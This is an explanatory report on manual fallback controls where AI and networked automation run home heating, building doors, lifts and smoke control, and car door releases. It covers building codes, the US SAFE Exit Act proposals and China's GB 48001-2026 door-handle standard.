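# Manual fallback modes in AI-controlled devices, buildings and utilities

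## What a manual fallback is and how AI control can remove it

A manual fallback is a way for a person to perform a device's or service's essential function when its normal automatic control is unavailable or wrong. Examples include the key slot in an electronic door lock and the hand-wheel on a motor-driven water valve. A function is essential if losing it endangers or seriously harms people, as with exit, heat, water or emergency calls. A door lock may also log who came home and when, but only opening the door is essential.

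For a long time, most household fallbacks were just the device's ordinary controls. A mechanical thermostat had a dial because there was no other way to set it. That changed as makers moved control into software, then onto distant servers, and recently into AI. An AI control layer is software that sits above a device's basic controller and uses machine learning or a language model (a program trained on text to read and write ordinary language) to decide settings or actions. A maker can add this layer and keep the dial, or treat the layer as a reason to leave the dial off.

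### One command through a heating system

Imagine a house with a gas boiler in the cellar. The owner asks a speaker in the kitchen to make the house a bit warmer. The speaker sends the recording to a data centre, where a language model, the AI control layer of this house, turns the request into a command to set the living-room thermostat to 22°C. The command goes to the thermostat manufacturer's server, then over the internet to the local controller. In this house, the local controller has two parts, a thermostat with a dial on the living-room wall and a relay box beside the boiler. The thermostat compares the room temperature, 21°C, with the new target and signals the relay box by radio. The relay closes, the gas valve opens and the burner lights.

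The owner could also have moved a slider in the phone app, which bypasses the language model, or turned the dial, which bypasses everything except the local controller and the boiler.

| What fails | What the household loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker or phone | Commands from that device | All other controls |
| AI control layer | Spoken requests and newly chosen settings | App slider, stored schedule, dial |
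| Maker's server or internet connection | Voice, app and remote control | Stored schedule, dial |
| Radio link from thermostat to relay box | Schedule and temperature regulation | A button on the relay box that turns the burner on and off |
| Relay box | Every command to the boiler | A separate switch at the boiler, if the installer fitted one |
| Valve, burner or mains power | The boiler's heat | A wood stove or other separate heater |

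Real products come close to this. Google's Nest thermostats can control a boiler through a box called the Heat Link, and Google tells owners to press the button on the box for heat if it loses contact with the thermostat. The system then ignores the schedule, and a boiler that normally varies its water temperature stops doing so. Heating continues until somebody turns it off by hand, even if the connection has returned. Engineers use the term "graceful degradation" for losing features in steps when parts fail while keeping the most important functions.

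The loss of the server, listed in the table, can become permanent. Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* set 25 October 2025 as the date when models from 2011 to 2014 would lose the app, remote control and software updates. Owners can still set those thermostats at the wall, but they lost a safety feature because Nest's smoke alarms disconnected from the thermostats and the emergency shut-off stopped working.

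Those owners kept local control, which works on the premises without the internet or the maker's servers. An offline Nest thermostat also keeps following its stored schedule, according to BGR's *Can You Use A Google Nest Thermostat Without Internet?*. How much local control a home has depends on what has failed. According to T3's *What happens to your smart home when the internet goes down?*, devices in the house can still reach one another if only the internet connection is lost, but a dead router cuts Wi-Fi devices off from one another and from the phone, and a power cut stops nearly everything without a battery. Fingas (2026) notes in *How To Keep Your Smart Home Running* that most smart-home devices need Wi-Fi, though some run through a hub of their own.

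Three terms for how equipment responds to a failure, such as a power cut, are easy to confuse. Fail-safe equipment goes to a harmless state. In the cellar, a spring shuts the gas valve when the current stops, which prevents unburnt gas from escaping but leaves the people upstairs without heating. A fail-safe lock unlocks when power is lost, so if the cellar door had one, the owner could walk in. A fail-secure lock stays locked from outside, and an owner without a key could not reach the boiler. Fail-operational equipment keeps working after a failure, usually through a second system. A spare relay box that takes over from a failed one would make the controller fail-operational, provided that the rules for switching between the two are sound.

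The button on the relay box may have corroded three winters ago. This would be a hidden failure, a fault in standby equipment that nobody notices until they test or need the equipment, and a house can have one for years.

The operator of a gas network relies on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. The relay box in the cellar is a very small example. If intruders get into the operator's office computers, the operator may use isolation, which means cutting vital control systems off from all other networks while continuing to deliver gas. A householder does the same on a small scale by unplugging the router while the heating keeps working.

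### Fallback, override and supervision

An override is a command a person uses to displace the automatic control while that control is still working. For example, the owner overrides the AI control layer by turning the dial back to 20°C when every layer is running and the AI has chosen 26°C. If the radio link is dead and the owner goes down to press the button, they are using a fallback.

A device can offer a manual fallback or an override without the other. The Heat Link's button is only a fallback, because it turns heating on only while the box has lost its connection to the thermostat. At all other times, Google directs people to the thermostat or the app. A "hold this temperature" command that exists only in an app can override the schedule on a normal day, but it isn't a fallback because it is unavailable when the server is down. Some faults require both. If the thermostat's sensor sticks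 at 25°C, the controller keeps running but responds to the wrong temperature, so the owner has to override it before heating the house by hand.

Human supervision of an AI is different from a manual fallback. A supervisor watches what the AI proposes or does, and approves, corrects or stops it. In October 2026 the controls company Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, an AI platform for running buildings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reported the company's technology chief as saying that humans will run it for now. That puts humans in charge during normal operation, but whether they could keep a building warm with the platform switched off depends on the panels and valves that the platform controls, and on whether they have ever used them.

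### Five ways a fallback can be missing

1. No physical control exists. The maker of the imagined thermostat replaces the dial with a blank glass disc and leaves all settings to voice and app.

2. A button exists but sends its signal through the server. It looks like a fallback and fails along with the thing it should replace. A partial version is common in lighting. Geerling, in *Smart home automation shouldn't be stupid*, lists what some smart switches need before a lamp comes on: power at the lamp, the switch and the hub, a reliable radio link between them, a hub that has not locked up and, often, an internet connection and a cloud account. He prefers switches whose paddle always works the lamp directly, with the radio as an addition.

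3. The control is hidden or unlabelled. The Heat Link's signals show how little it takes. With manual heating on, Google tells owners of the third-generation thermostat to look for a solid green light and owners of the second generation to look for a blinking yellow one. On the Nest Thermostat E, a pulsing green light means that manual heating is off. Few people will have learned this before the night they need it.

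4. Software locks it. The button is present and wired to the relay, but the controller ignores it under conditions that the maker chose. Such a lock can be sensible, as it may be on the Heat Link, where it keeps two controls from contradicting each other. It is only as good as the condition, though, and an owner generally cannot change that.

5. Nobody knows how to use it. On the Google Nest Community forum an owner complained of being unable to set the heat by hand without Wi-Fi, and a member of Google's staff replied that the thermostat should still work locally. One forum thread is thin evidence, and it does not settle whether the device or the instructions were at fault. For a cold household the result is the same.

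### AI in home and building controls in 2026

All five of these defects can occur without AI, but they matter more now because AI control layers have spread quickly. Amazon opened Alexa+, its assistant built on language models, to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). Customers who upgrade increase their use of smart-home controls by nearly 50% in the first month, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026). The same announcement shows decisions moving from users to the assistant. In its example, a customer describes a muddy football shirt with a cold-wash label, and the assistant picks one of the washing machine's 30 cycles. Bosch, Whirlpool, the lock brand Yale Home and the water-valve brand Moen Flo are among the first to connect their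 products in this way.

Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists it as open for early access in 20 countries. Reviewers mostly like the new assistants. A Consumer Reports writer who had used Alexa+ for some months found it a big step forward for controlling a home, despite an occasional odd glitch.

Large buildings often use another kind of AI, machine-learning programs that adjust heating, ventilation and air conditioning to suit weather and occupancy. Some do this without a person approving each change. *Elevate Your Building Operations with Smart Building Artificial Intelligence*, from the equipment maker Trane, advertises a product that finds and carries out energy savings "without human intervention". This sort of control cut energy use by nearly 15% at three Amazon grocery warehouses, more than double the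 target, and Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) announced plans for more than 30 sites. DBTA's *Johnson Controls Debuts AI Powered OpenBlue Platform* reported that Johnson Controls has extended autonomous control to air handling. The company names hospitals among the places where this matters most. Memoori's *AI Strategies of the Smart Building Incumbents* (2026) found that every major company in the field now claims to have an AI strategy.

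Language models have made less progress in these buildings. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026. None reported sustained operation, and none had a method ready for industry to adopt. For now, the researchers see the models as a way to make manuals, sensor names and fault records usable, and leave control itself to conventional machine learning and predictive control. Some products already go further. Forge Cognition, on trial at a campus of the chipmaker Nvidia, includes AI agents that can coordinate actions across a building's existing systems on their own, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026).

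### What AI adds to ordinary automation

Plain timers and thermostats can fail too, but AI control worsens four other problems that already existed to some extent.

AI control can remove a manual fallback by making a device depend on remote computing. Until March 2025, owners of three Echo speaker and display models could have the device process their spoken requests locally. Amazon then withdrew the option. ChannelNews' *Amazon Discontinues Local Voice Processing for Echo Devices* reports the company's explanation that the generative AI features it was preparing need cloud computing power. However, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, built an assistant that runs entirely inside the home on a small model. An AI control layer can therefore be under local control if the maker wants it to be.

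Updates may also change how any connected device behaves overnight. Google tells users that a home that has moved to Gemini for Home cannot return to the older assistant, and that a device that becomes compatible later switches over automatically. With ordinary software, the maker can usually list the menus or features that an update changes. But a new language model may respond differently to a command the family has used for years, and nobody can list in advance every command affected.

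AI control can also produce commands that are wrong but plausible. Masood and colleagues tested three small language models on a home whose only thermostat was in the living room, and asked them to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that did not exist. Two of the models instead reset the living-room thermostat, one to 24°C and the other to 26°C. When told "good night, secure the front door", the largest model produced a command to unlock the door, then one to lock it. Their own system avoids many of these errors by choosing only among devices and operations the home has, and by refusing when its confidence falls below a threshold. But when asked to make a 21°C room "a bit warmer", it selected 26°C.

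Larger models do better. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tested 13 models in simulated homes. The best, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, carried out 94% of single commands correctly when it could query the home as it worked. The remaining 6% would be a more serious problem with a front door than with lamps. The model scored 64% on automations that a time or an event should trigger later. Stronger models have come out since, and the scores have probably risen.

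When an AI system sends a wrong but plausible command, nothing has broken, so no warning light comes on, and a button that works only after a lost connection does not work. The household needs to notice the error and have an override that works while the system is still connected.

The last difficulty is that one fault can affect many homes at once, whereas a stuck relay leaves only one house cold. *It's time for smart home devices to have local failover options*, from Stacey on IoT, recounts how a faulty server update stopped Nest cameras from recording for 17 hours. A cloud outage has since disabled smart beds. If one language model interprets commands for millions of homes, a bad update can affect all of them together, and neighbours who might have offered each other a warm room may have no heating either.

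### Five positions on securing a fallback

People who accept all of this still disagree about who or what should ensure that such devices can be operated by hand. Supporters of a legal requirement want the state to make manufacturers and builders provide a manual fallback for every essential function, since buyers seldom discover that one is missing until they need it. Advocates of owners' rights would rather guarantee people the means to repair, modify and run what they have bought, even after the maker stops supporting it. Defenders of free choice for makers and buyers reply that a fallback costs money and can create hazards, so buyers should be free to decide whether to pay for one. Some engineers trust a second automatic system more than a tired person working in the dark, and want an automatic fallback that needs no human. Others worry more about water and power companies than about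 individual houses, and want utilities to prove in practice that they can run without AI.

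## The case for a legal requirement and the precedent of building codes

People who want the state to require manual fallbacks rely on five premises:

1. Some functions must continue when their normal control fails.
2. AI and network control add failures that strike many users at once.
3. Buyers cannot see a missing fallback or put a price on it.
4. A manual mode restores the function often enough.
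5. It costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five hold, they argue, the law should require a manual fallback for every essential function.

### The premises and the objections to them

Almost everyone agrees that a person in a burning building must be able to leave it, but people disagree about how many other functions are essential. Heat from a boiler is essential in Minnesota in January but only a comfort in May. An opponent can add that a household with a wood stove, or a neighbour who has one, stays warm even if the boiler stops. A law would need a definite list of essential functions, and someone would have to justify each one.

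In *A Rubicon* (2018), the security researcher Dan Geer argued that software mechanisms almost always share a way of failing, so many users can be hit at once, while manual mechanisms almost never do. He wrote that society depends on software through so many hidden links that nobody can calculate the total risk, and that long periods without trouble tempt people to depend on it more. In The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, he explained that a spare copy of the same system helps when somebody knocks down a telephone pole, but can help a hostile state, because an attack that breaks one copy also breaks the other. He therefore wants the second mechanism to be of a different kind.

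Opponents reply that a bad batch of mechanical valves also fails in every house that has one. They can also accept the danger but argue that perhaps the law should require only local control, without the dial. Local control is a good safeguard against outages but a weaker one against faulty updates, which can break the local program too.

Buyers cannot easily tell in a shop whether a heating controller works without internet, and few test it by unplugging the router before the return period ends. A "works without internet" label could let them decide for themselves and cost less than a mandate. But it would not help hotel guests, hospital patients and office workers, who depend on equipment that somebody else chose.

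A law that requires only that a manual mode exist may do little to ensure that it works when needed, because standby equipment decays and people forget how to use it. Geer himself demands an analog option that is "accessible, continuously exercised". A useful requirement would therefore have to include regular tests.

Cost is the easiest premise to quantify. Suppose a hand control adds $10 to the price of a heating controller that lasts ten years, or $1 a year. If one home in 1,000 has a dangerous control failure each year, and the hand control works in eight cases out of ten, it prevents 0.0008 such failures per home per year. The requirement then pays for itself if an average failure does more than $1,250 of harm. These figures are invented. If failures were ten times rarer, the threshold would be $12,500, and any harm that fallbacks do, such as burglaries made possible by a keyhole, would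 raise it further. Geer makes a separate cost argument, that society has already paid for the manual equipment it still owns and could never afford to rebuild it once it was gone. This is a strong argument for keeping old hand-wheels, but it doesn't support adding a dial to a product that never had one.

Geer would secure manual means "by force of law where necessary". His one example is a Massachusetts law that requires shops to accept cash. He also compares security to a theatre with enough tested exits that an audience forced to leave would miss only the rest of the play. Lawmakers have long required such exits in theatres and most other buildings.

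### Powered exit doors

Building codes in the United States are usually based on a model code. The International Code Council publishes the International Building Code (IBC) and its companions, together called the I-Codes, and the National Fire Protection Association publishes NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code. These codes become binding only when a state or city adopts them, often with amendments, so several editions are in force at once.

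California's 2025 code follows the IBC on powered doors. *Power Source for Electrically Powered Doors* (2026), a notice from HCAI, the state's hospital-building authority, quotes the rule. When the power fails, people must be able to open a powered exit door by hand, using no more than 50 pounds of force (220 N) to start it moving and 15 pounds (67 N) to open it fully. The door must also open from any position when somebody pushes from inside, even if it is a sliding door that has stopped halfway. Many sliding panels meet this requirement by swinging outward. According to iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2025), a column on door hardware, NFPA 101 exempts sliding doors that serve fewer than 50 people if they slide by hand and carry a sign, but the IBC has no such exception.

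According to HCAI, an automatic door in California may take up to 50 pounds of force to open once its power is gone. The normal limit for an interior hinged door on a wheelchair route is 5 pounds. HCAI also warns that a wheelchair user could be trapped where there is too little room beside the latch. A door with this problem must have backup power, which in a hospital has to come on within 10 seconds, so the code already relies on a second automatic system for some people. Until March 2026, HCAI required backup power for every powered door in an acute-care hospital. It now requires it only for certain groups of doors, including motion-sensor doors on exit routes and wide corridor doors for beds.

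Powered doors must meet a product standard before installation. NFPA 101 also requires yearly inspections of several kinds of exit door if the chapter on that type of building calls for them.

### Electrically locked doors

An electric lock is harder to reconcile with escape, because it is meant to hold a door shut. The City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Building Code* (2021), an amended IBC, permits an exit lock that a sensor releases when somebody approaches. The lock must also open if it or the sensor loses power. When the fire alarm or sprinklers start, it must open and stay open until somebody resets the alarm. A button marked "PUSH TO EXIT" must be within five feet of the door. Pressing it must cut the lock's power directly, "independent of other electronics", for at least 30 seconds, so the button can't depend on a server.

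Seattle also permits locks that delay people leaving, which shops use against theft. Pushing the door for no more than three seconds must start a countdown that nobody can cancel, and the door must open within 15 seconds, or 30 if the building official agrees. There must be no delay if the power fails or the sprinklers or fire detectors activate. The lock units must be listed under UL 294, a product standard for access-control equipment.

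Owners can meet these rules and still keep a building locked from the outside. Many office doors have an electric lock that controls entry only, and an inside handle that always works. According to iDigHardware's column, such a door must meet the same rules as any mechanical one: it must open with a single motion, without a key, tool or special knowledge. The lock can therefore be fail-secure without trapping anybody. The ban on special knowledge would also rule out anything like the Heat Link's blinking lights. As iDigHardware's *Catching Up... What Has Changed in the I-Codes* (2025) explains, the 2024 editions make clear that every door with access control must either open readily from inside or meet the rules for special locks.

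The codes also had gaps, some of which lasted for years. A person fleeing down a smoky stairwell may need to get back onto another floor, but earlier editions of the IBC relied on someone throwing a switch to unlock the stairwell doors. *Changes to UL 294* (2022), by the lock manufacturer SDC, points out that nobody might be there to throw the switch, and that the code did not specify what the locks should do in a power cut. Most of the industry fitted fail-safe locks anyway, and the 2024 IBC resolved the issue.

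### Lifts under a firefighter's key

Lifts in the United States follow ASME A17.1, a safety code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. ASME (2007) requires firefighters' operation on every automatic lift, except very short ones that pass through no floor and whose shafts need not be fire-resistant. In Phase I, a key switch at the landing or a smoke detector sends the cars to a set floor, where they open their doors and stop responding to passengers' calls. The switch must have three positions and must not move without a deliberate action. In Phase II, a firefighter takes the key into a car and operates the car from inside.

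The City of New York's *Emergency operation and signaling devices* adds that no device measuring load may prevent either phase of emergency operation. An overload sensor normally holds a full lift at the landing, but under this rule a firefighter's command overrides the sensor during a fire.

These rules don't limit force or time, but they require frequent tests. Health Facilities Management's *ASHE seeks feedback on firefighter's elevator-recall testing* quotes the federal rule that hospitals must operate the service every month and keep a written record. The Michigan Administrative Code's *Firefighters' emergency operation* requires a quarterly test that includes a recall by key and a run of at least one floor under Phase II. In Ontario, the owner is responsible for testing, and the regulator, TSSA, provides a checklist. One step is to turn the key off while the car is away from the recall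 floor and check whether the doors close and the car returns.

### Smoke-control panels

Smoke control uses fans and dampers, the movable flaps in air ducts, to keep escape routes breathable. The International Building Code requires it in high-rise and underground buildings and in large open spaces such as atriums, according to ACHR News' *How Reliable Is Your Smoke Control System*. The same fans often cool the building in normal use, so fire rules and AI energy management are most likely to conflict over smoke control.

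The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel* requires buildings with mechanical smoke control to have a panel with an on-auto-off switch for each fan that other building controls can also operate. A firefighter's "on" or "off" setting overrides all other controls, including devices that protect equipment, such as the cut-out that stops a fan before a coil freezes. Other controls can operate the fan again only when somebody turns the switch back to "auto". One municipal code, published online by American Legal Publishing, goes further and prohibits any other switches on these fans and dampers.

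Two phrases in the Massachusetts text could matter for AI. The rule protects the panel against any other control point "within the building". An AI service in a distant data centre is outside the building, but its commands must pass through a controller inside it, so an inspector would probably still apply the rule, though the wording predates such services. An exception also lets officials approve a computer in place of the switches on complex systems if it takes "plain English commands". The drafters presumably had menus in mind, but a vendor could now offer a language model under the same wording.

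Some of the equipment must be completely separate from building automation. City of Seattle rules require high-rises to have stairway fans that are independent of the other ventilation and start when a fire alarm goes off anywhere in the building. The fans must keep the air pressure in the stairs between 25 and 87 pascals above that of the adjacent area. The upper limit allows people to push the doors open against the air. At 87 pascals, the air presses on a door 0.9 m wide and 2.1 m high, an area of 1.9 m², with a force of about 164 N. Someone pushing at the edge opposite the hinges needs about half that force, 82 N, plus whatever the door closer adds. The limit for starting such a door is 133 N. At twice the pressure, the force needed to overcome the air alone would exceed that limit and could keep people out of the stairs.

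Seattle will not issue a certificate of occupancy, the permit to move in, until the building official finds that the smoke-control rules have been met. Every device must carry a tag showing who last tested it successfully and when. After the certificate is issued, the International Fire Code requires tests twice a year for dedicated systems and once a year for those that share fans with ordinary ventilation, according to ACHR News' *Code-Required Periodic Testing of Life Safety Dampers*. The difference makes sense because a broken dedicated fan can go unnoticed for months, while people get hot and complain when a shared fan breaks. Some cities relax the schedule, including Henderson, where owners with approval can spread the tests over two years or, in some cases, five.

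### A fire in an AI-managed office

A hypothetical ten-storey office stands in a city that has adopted all the rules described so far. Its owner has handed control of the doors, lifts and ventilation to an AI service in a distant data centre. One afternoon a contractor digs through the internet cable. The building still has power, so even the fail-safe electric locks, which open when they lose power, stay shut. On the seventh floor, the access-control computer has frozen while waiting for the server, and the sensor no longer opens the glass door to the stairs. A visitor presses the exit button, which cuts the current to the lock, and leaves.

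Twenty minutes later a battery charger catches fire in a storeroom on the same floor. A smoke detector signals the fire alarm panel over its own wiring. The alarm opens the lobby barriers, starts the stairway fans, recalls the lifts to the ground floor and releases the sensor-controlled locks, which stay released until somebody resets the alarm. None of these signals passes through the AI service. When the lobby loses power, the sliding entrance door stops a hand's width open, and the first person to reach it pushes it outward.

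A wheelchair user on the ninth floor is worse off because the lifts are not working. She can call for help from the landing, using a system with a battery that must last 90 minutes. If nobody is on duty to answer, the system has to dial out by telephone. If the owner has moved that telephone line onto the internet connection, her call will not go through, because the battery does not power the internet equipment.

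Firefighters arrive and turn the seventh-floor supply fan to "off". One of them takes a lift to the fifth floor with hoses and air tanks. Then the contractor repairs the cable. The AI service receives a reading of 34°C from the seventh floor, treats this as a cooling problem and orders the supply fan to full speed. That would normally be the right command, but now it would blow fresh air onto a fire. The fan stays off because its switch is not on "auto".

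### Why the codes work

The codes still work in this example because they regulate doors, lifts and fans, regardless of what controls them. Nobody had to foresee AI to require that 50 pounds of force be enough to move a door. The codes also allow software to perform safety functions. The City of Bellevue's *International Building Code Section 909.11 amended* requires emergency power for energy management systems that also control smoke, so an owner who relies on a computer for smoke control must keep it running when the power fails.

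The building-code rules also cover few functions, mostly getting people out, keeping smoke away from them and letting firefighters work. An inspector can check most of the rules with a spring gauge, a stopwatch or a key. By contrast, two honest inspectors could read a rule that an AI system must "support meaningful human control" in opposite ways. The building rules have force because an owner whose building fails the smoke-control test cannot get the permit needed for tenants to move in. Repeated tests partly address the worry that fallbacks decay, and the ban on requiring special knowledge partly addresses the worry that nobody can use them.

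All of this is good evidence that governments can write and enforce a requirement for manual operation, but weaker evidence about cost. An exit door serves hundreds of people over its life, and fire can kill within minutes, whereas a thermostat dial serves one household, which usually has hours to find another source of heat.

### Recent changes to the codes

The International Code Council's 2027 codes became final in August 2026. Their changes for doors mostly concern ordinary hardware. BHMA, the trade association of lock and hinge makers, says one of its successful proposals makes classroom locks mandatory instead of optional and requires locks on schools' exterior doors. According to iDigHardware, single-user toilet rooms will be allowed to have a bolt as well as a latch on the door, as long as people can release them one after the other.

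None of these changes mentions AI. The closest thing to a rule on smart access is in a product standard for low-powered automatic doors. These doors open when someone performs a "knowing act", such as pressing a plate. The Construction Specifier's *Power-operated doors* reports that the latest version of the standard counts using a phone app as a knowing act. The standard still limits the force needed to stop the door or open it by hand, so an app can add a way to open the door without replacing opening it by hand.

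### Where the codes stop

New editions of building codes mainly govern new construction and major alterations. Seattle, for instance, exempts existing buildings from providing wheelchair-accessible exit routes. An owner can install AI controls in a 1970s tower without upgrading its original smoke control, or adding any if it was built without it.

The fire rules also don't cover comfort, even when it affects health. The City of Bellevue's *International Fire Code Section 909.1 amended* states that smoke control is for evacuating or relocating people, and is not intended for "the timely restoration of operations". The Massachusetts panel is only for the fire department to use in an emergency. If the AI in the imagined office let the seventh floor reach 34°C on a day without a fire, the staff there would have no right to use the switch for the right fan, even though it is only a few floors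 below them.

The exit rule is weaker for private homes. Seattle allows a deadbolt or chain on the door of a house or flat if people inside can open it without a key or tool. A smart lock with a knob on the inside and no keyhole outside therefore complies. The rule protects a tenant who needs to get out, but not one who is locked out. The rules on exits, lifts and smoke do not cover home boilers.

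Extending the codes to manual controls would mean persuading people who watch costs closely. NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports that the American home builders' association had a success rate of 85% on proposals affecting residential construction. Builders do not hold a veto, since the association lost some disputes, including one over wider flood-resistance rules. But an advocate of compulsory thermostat dials would still have to justify the cost at code hearings, and could point to less obvious deaths than those caused by fire.

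A manual fallback requirement in building codes would cover only what builders install. People don't apply for a permit to install a new thermostat, and no inspector checks whether it has a dial. Governments can impose similar requirements on mass-produced goods, as China has done by requiring mechanical releases on car doors.

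## What product, service and AI law already requires

Governments have gone further in requiring a manual fallback for car doors than for any other mass-produced product. In older cars, the inside handle pulls a rod or cable that releases the latch. In many electric cars, the handle or button signals a motor to release it. Many of these cars also have outside handles that lie flush with the bodywork and slide out for use. These hidden handles spread quickly through Chinese electric cars after 2020 because they reduce air resistance and look advanced, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details*. These doors don't need AI, but as with the imagined thermostat, makers could leave out the mechanical part once a signal could operate the device.

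An electric latch needs power from the car's low-voltage system, and a crash can cut that power.

### Crashes and trapped passengers

Bloomberg found at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026). In several cases, people survived a high-speed impact, then died or were seriously injured in the fire. CarExpert describes a European crash in which firefighters could not work the electric handles from outside; three people died and one child escaped.

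Car doors have also trapped people when there was no crash. In September 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation into certain Tesla Model Y cars after several complaints about trapped children. According to CarExpert, the outside handles had stopped working. A toddler strapped into a rear seat can't be expected to find an emergency lever.

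These numbers are small. More than 100 people a day die on American roads, according to Consumer Reports, so the 15 known deaths equal less than four hours of US road deaths. Some of the 15 people might have died even with a better handle, for instance if the impact had knocked them out, but journalists will also have missed some cases. Chinese crash investigators recorded a 47% rise in accidents linked to faulty door handles in 2024, and hidden handles accounted for 82% of them, Gasgoo reports. It is hard to judge the risk from those percentages without the number of accidents or the share of cars with hidden handles. The stronger argument for a rule is that the part needed to fix the problem is simple and has existed for a long time.

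### A lever that the driver could not find

Kevin Clouse of Georgia had a head-on collision in his 2022 Tesla Model 3 in 2023. The electronic door controls failed and the car caught fire. He could not find the manual release, so he climbed into the back and got out through a rear window (Kovac, 2026, *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*). In November 2025 Clouse asked NHTSA to investigate the release as a defect. Fortune (2025) quotes his complaint that it is "hidden, unlabeled, and not intuitive to locate during an emergency".

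The front doors of his car have a mechanical release, a lever in front of the window switches that opens the door when pulled up. The owner's manual shows where it is, but the lever in the illustration has no label. The rear doors have no mechanical release. The car therefore has two defects that household devices can also have: a hidden control in the front and a missing one in the back.

NHTSA (2026) denied the petition in July. Among about 179,000 cars, it had found only one complaint about a concealed release, which concerned Clouse's car. This is weak evidence that the lever is easy to find, since few of the other owners will ever have needed it. NHTSA accepted that a release that is hard to find could lead to death or severe injury. It also pointed out that the American standard for door locks and latches, FMVSS 206, does not regulate where an emergency release is placed or how it is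 labelled. The standard exists mainly to keep doors shut in a crash so that people are not thrown out.

NHTSA preferred to deal with the problem through a new rule. It granted a Silicon Valley engineer's separate petition for a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all motor vehicles. Granting the petition commits the agency to gathering evidence and comments, but not to issuing a rule. The engineer wanted the rule to cover cars sold from January 2030. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety told Kovac that this date was unlikely, and that other vehicle-safety rules have taken up to 15 years.

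### What Congress dropped

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Exit Act of 2026* (2026), which Robin Kelly of Illinois introduced in January, would give NHTSA two years to write a rule and carmakers up to two more to comply. The rule would have to require an easy-to-find manual release on each door that works without power, cover labelling, and ensure rescuers have a way in when the car has lost power. Claims Journal's *Auto Safety Bill Targeting Electric Doors Advances in US House* (2026) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan called for "a clear manual backup when these systems fail" at a subcommittee session in February.

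By May the proposal had become one section of a larger bill on motor vehicles. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would require a "readily accessible" mechanical release on the inside of each door next to a seat. It omits the original proposal's provisions on labelling and rescuers' access, and allows three years for the rule and three for compliance. The House energy and commerce committee approved the larger bill by 48 votes to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*.

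Losing outside access matters more than the extra two years, because an inside lever does not help a toddler in the rear seat or an unconscious driver whom firefighters are trying to reach. The bill was due to move alongside a $580 billion transport package. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026) described the package as stalled, and by late July neither chamber had passed it. If the May text became law at the start of 2027, makers might not have to comply until 2033.

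### China's standard

China moved much faster. Its industry ministry announced the project in May 2025, worked with more than 40 carmakers, suppliers and test institutions, and had a mandatory national standard, GB 48001-2026, ready for publication on 28 January 2026. The standard covers passenger cars and light goods vehicles. Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release on the outside and at least one on the inside, according to Gasgoo's *Officially Released! Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives* (2026). Michigan Public's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026) explains that the ban applies to handles that are exclusively electronic, although news reports often call it a ban on hidden handles. A maker may keep the electric button if the door also opens mechanically.

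The outside handle must be in a set zone on or near the door, with enough free space around it for a hand. Testers check this space with a standard block. The handle must also withstand a pull of at least 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50 kg object, without breaking or coming off.

The inside release must be clearly visible and unobstructed, on the door or within 300 mm of the door's edge. If the lock is on the door, the centre of the release must be forward of the seated person's hip and no more than 680 mm above it, so that nobody has to reach backwards. Ordinary inside handles must withstand 200 newtons, and electronic buttons must withstand 50 newtons. A permanent symbol at least 10 mm by 7 mm must stand out against its background, and any written instructions must be at least 6 mm high.

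Testers check the doors of a car with electric latches twice, once with the car stationary and the power off, and once after a crash test. Both times the doors must open mechanically, without tools.

These requirements are easy to measure, like the exit-door rules in American building codes. But the American codes limit how hard a person must push to open a door, while the Chinese figures set the pulling force a handle must withstand without breaking. A handle that survives 500 newtons can still be too stiff for a child to open. The tests also take place before a model goes on sale, so they cannot detect a hidden failure such as a release cable that seizes after eight winters.

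The standard takes effect in stages. New models submitted for approval from 1 January 2027 must meet every requirement except the one on hand space, which they must meet by 1 January 2028. Models already approved have until 1 January 2029 to comply. Li (2026), in *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*, gives the same final dates and says the ministry had power cuts, severe collisions and overheating batteries in mind.

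In August 2026 China's market regulator ordered a recall of more than four million cars already on the road, from 11 manufacturers, because their inside emergency releases blended into the surrounding trim. The releases worked, but people might not find them in time. Popa (2026), in *China is recalling millions of EVs*, reports that nearly 2.98 million of the cars were Teslas. Xiaomi had to recall 390,435 cars and Leapmotor 371,200. Most makers will add a warning label, and several will also change the software so that the windows drop after an impact. The software change is an automatic fallback, and it presumably works only if the car still has power to lower the windows.

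A label is a modest remedy for a potentially fatal hazard, but fitting new levers to four million finished cars would be a huge job. The recall supports Geer's point that keeping a manual mechanism is much cheaper than restoring it. It also weakens the claim that buyers can protect themselves, since millions of them chose cars whose emergency release the regulator considered too hard to see.

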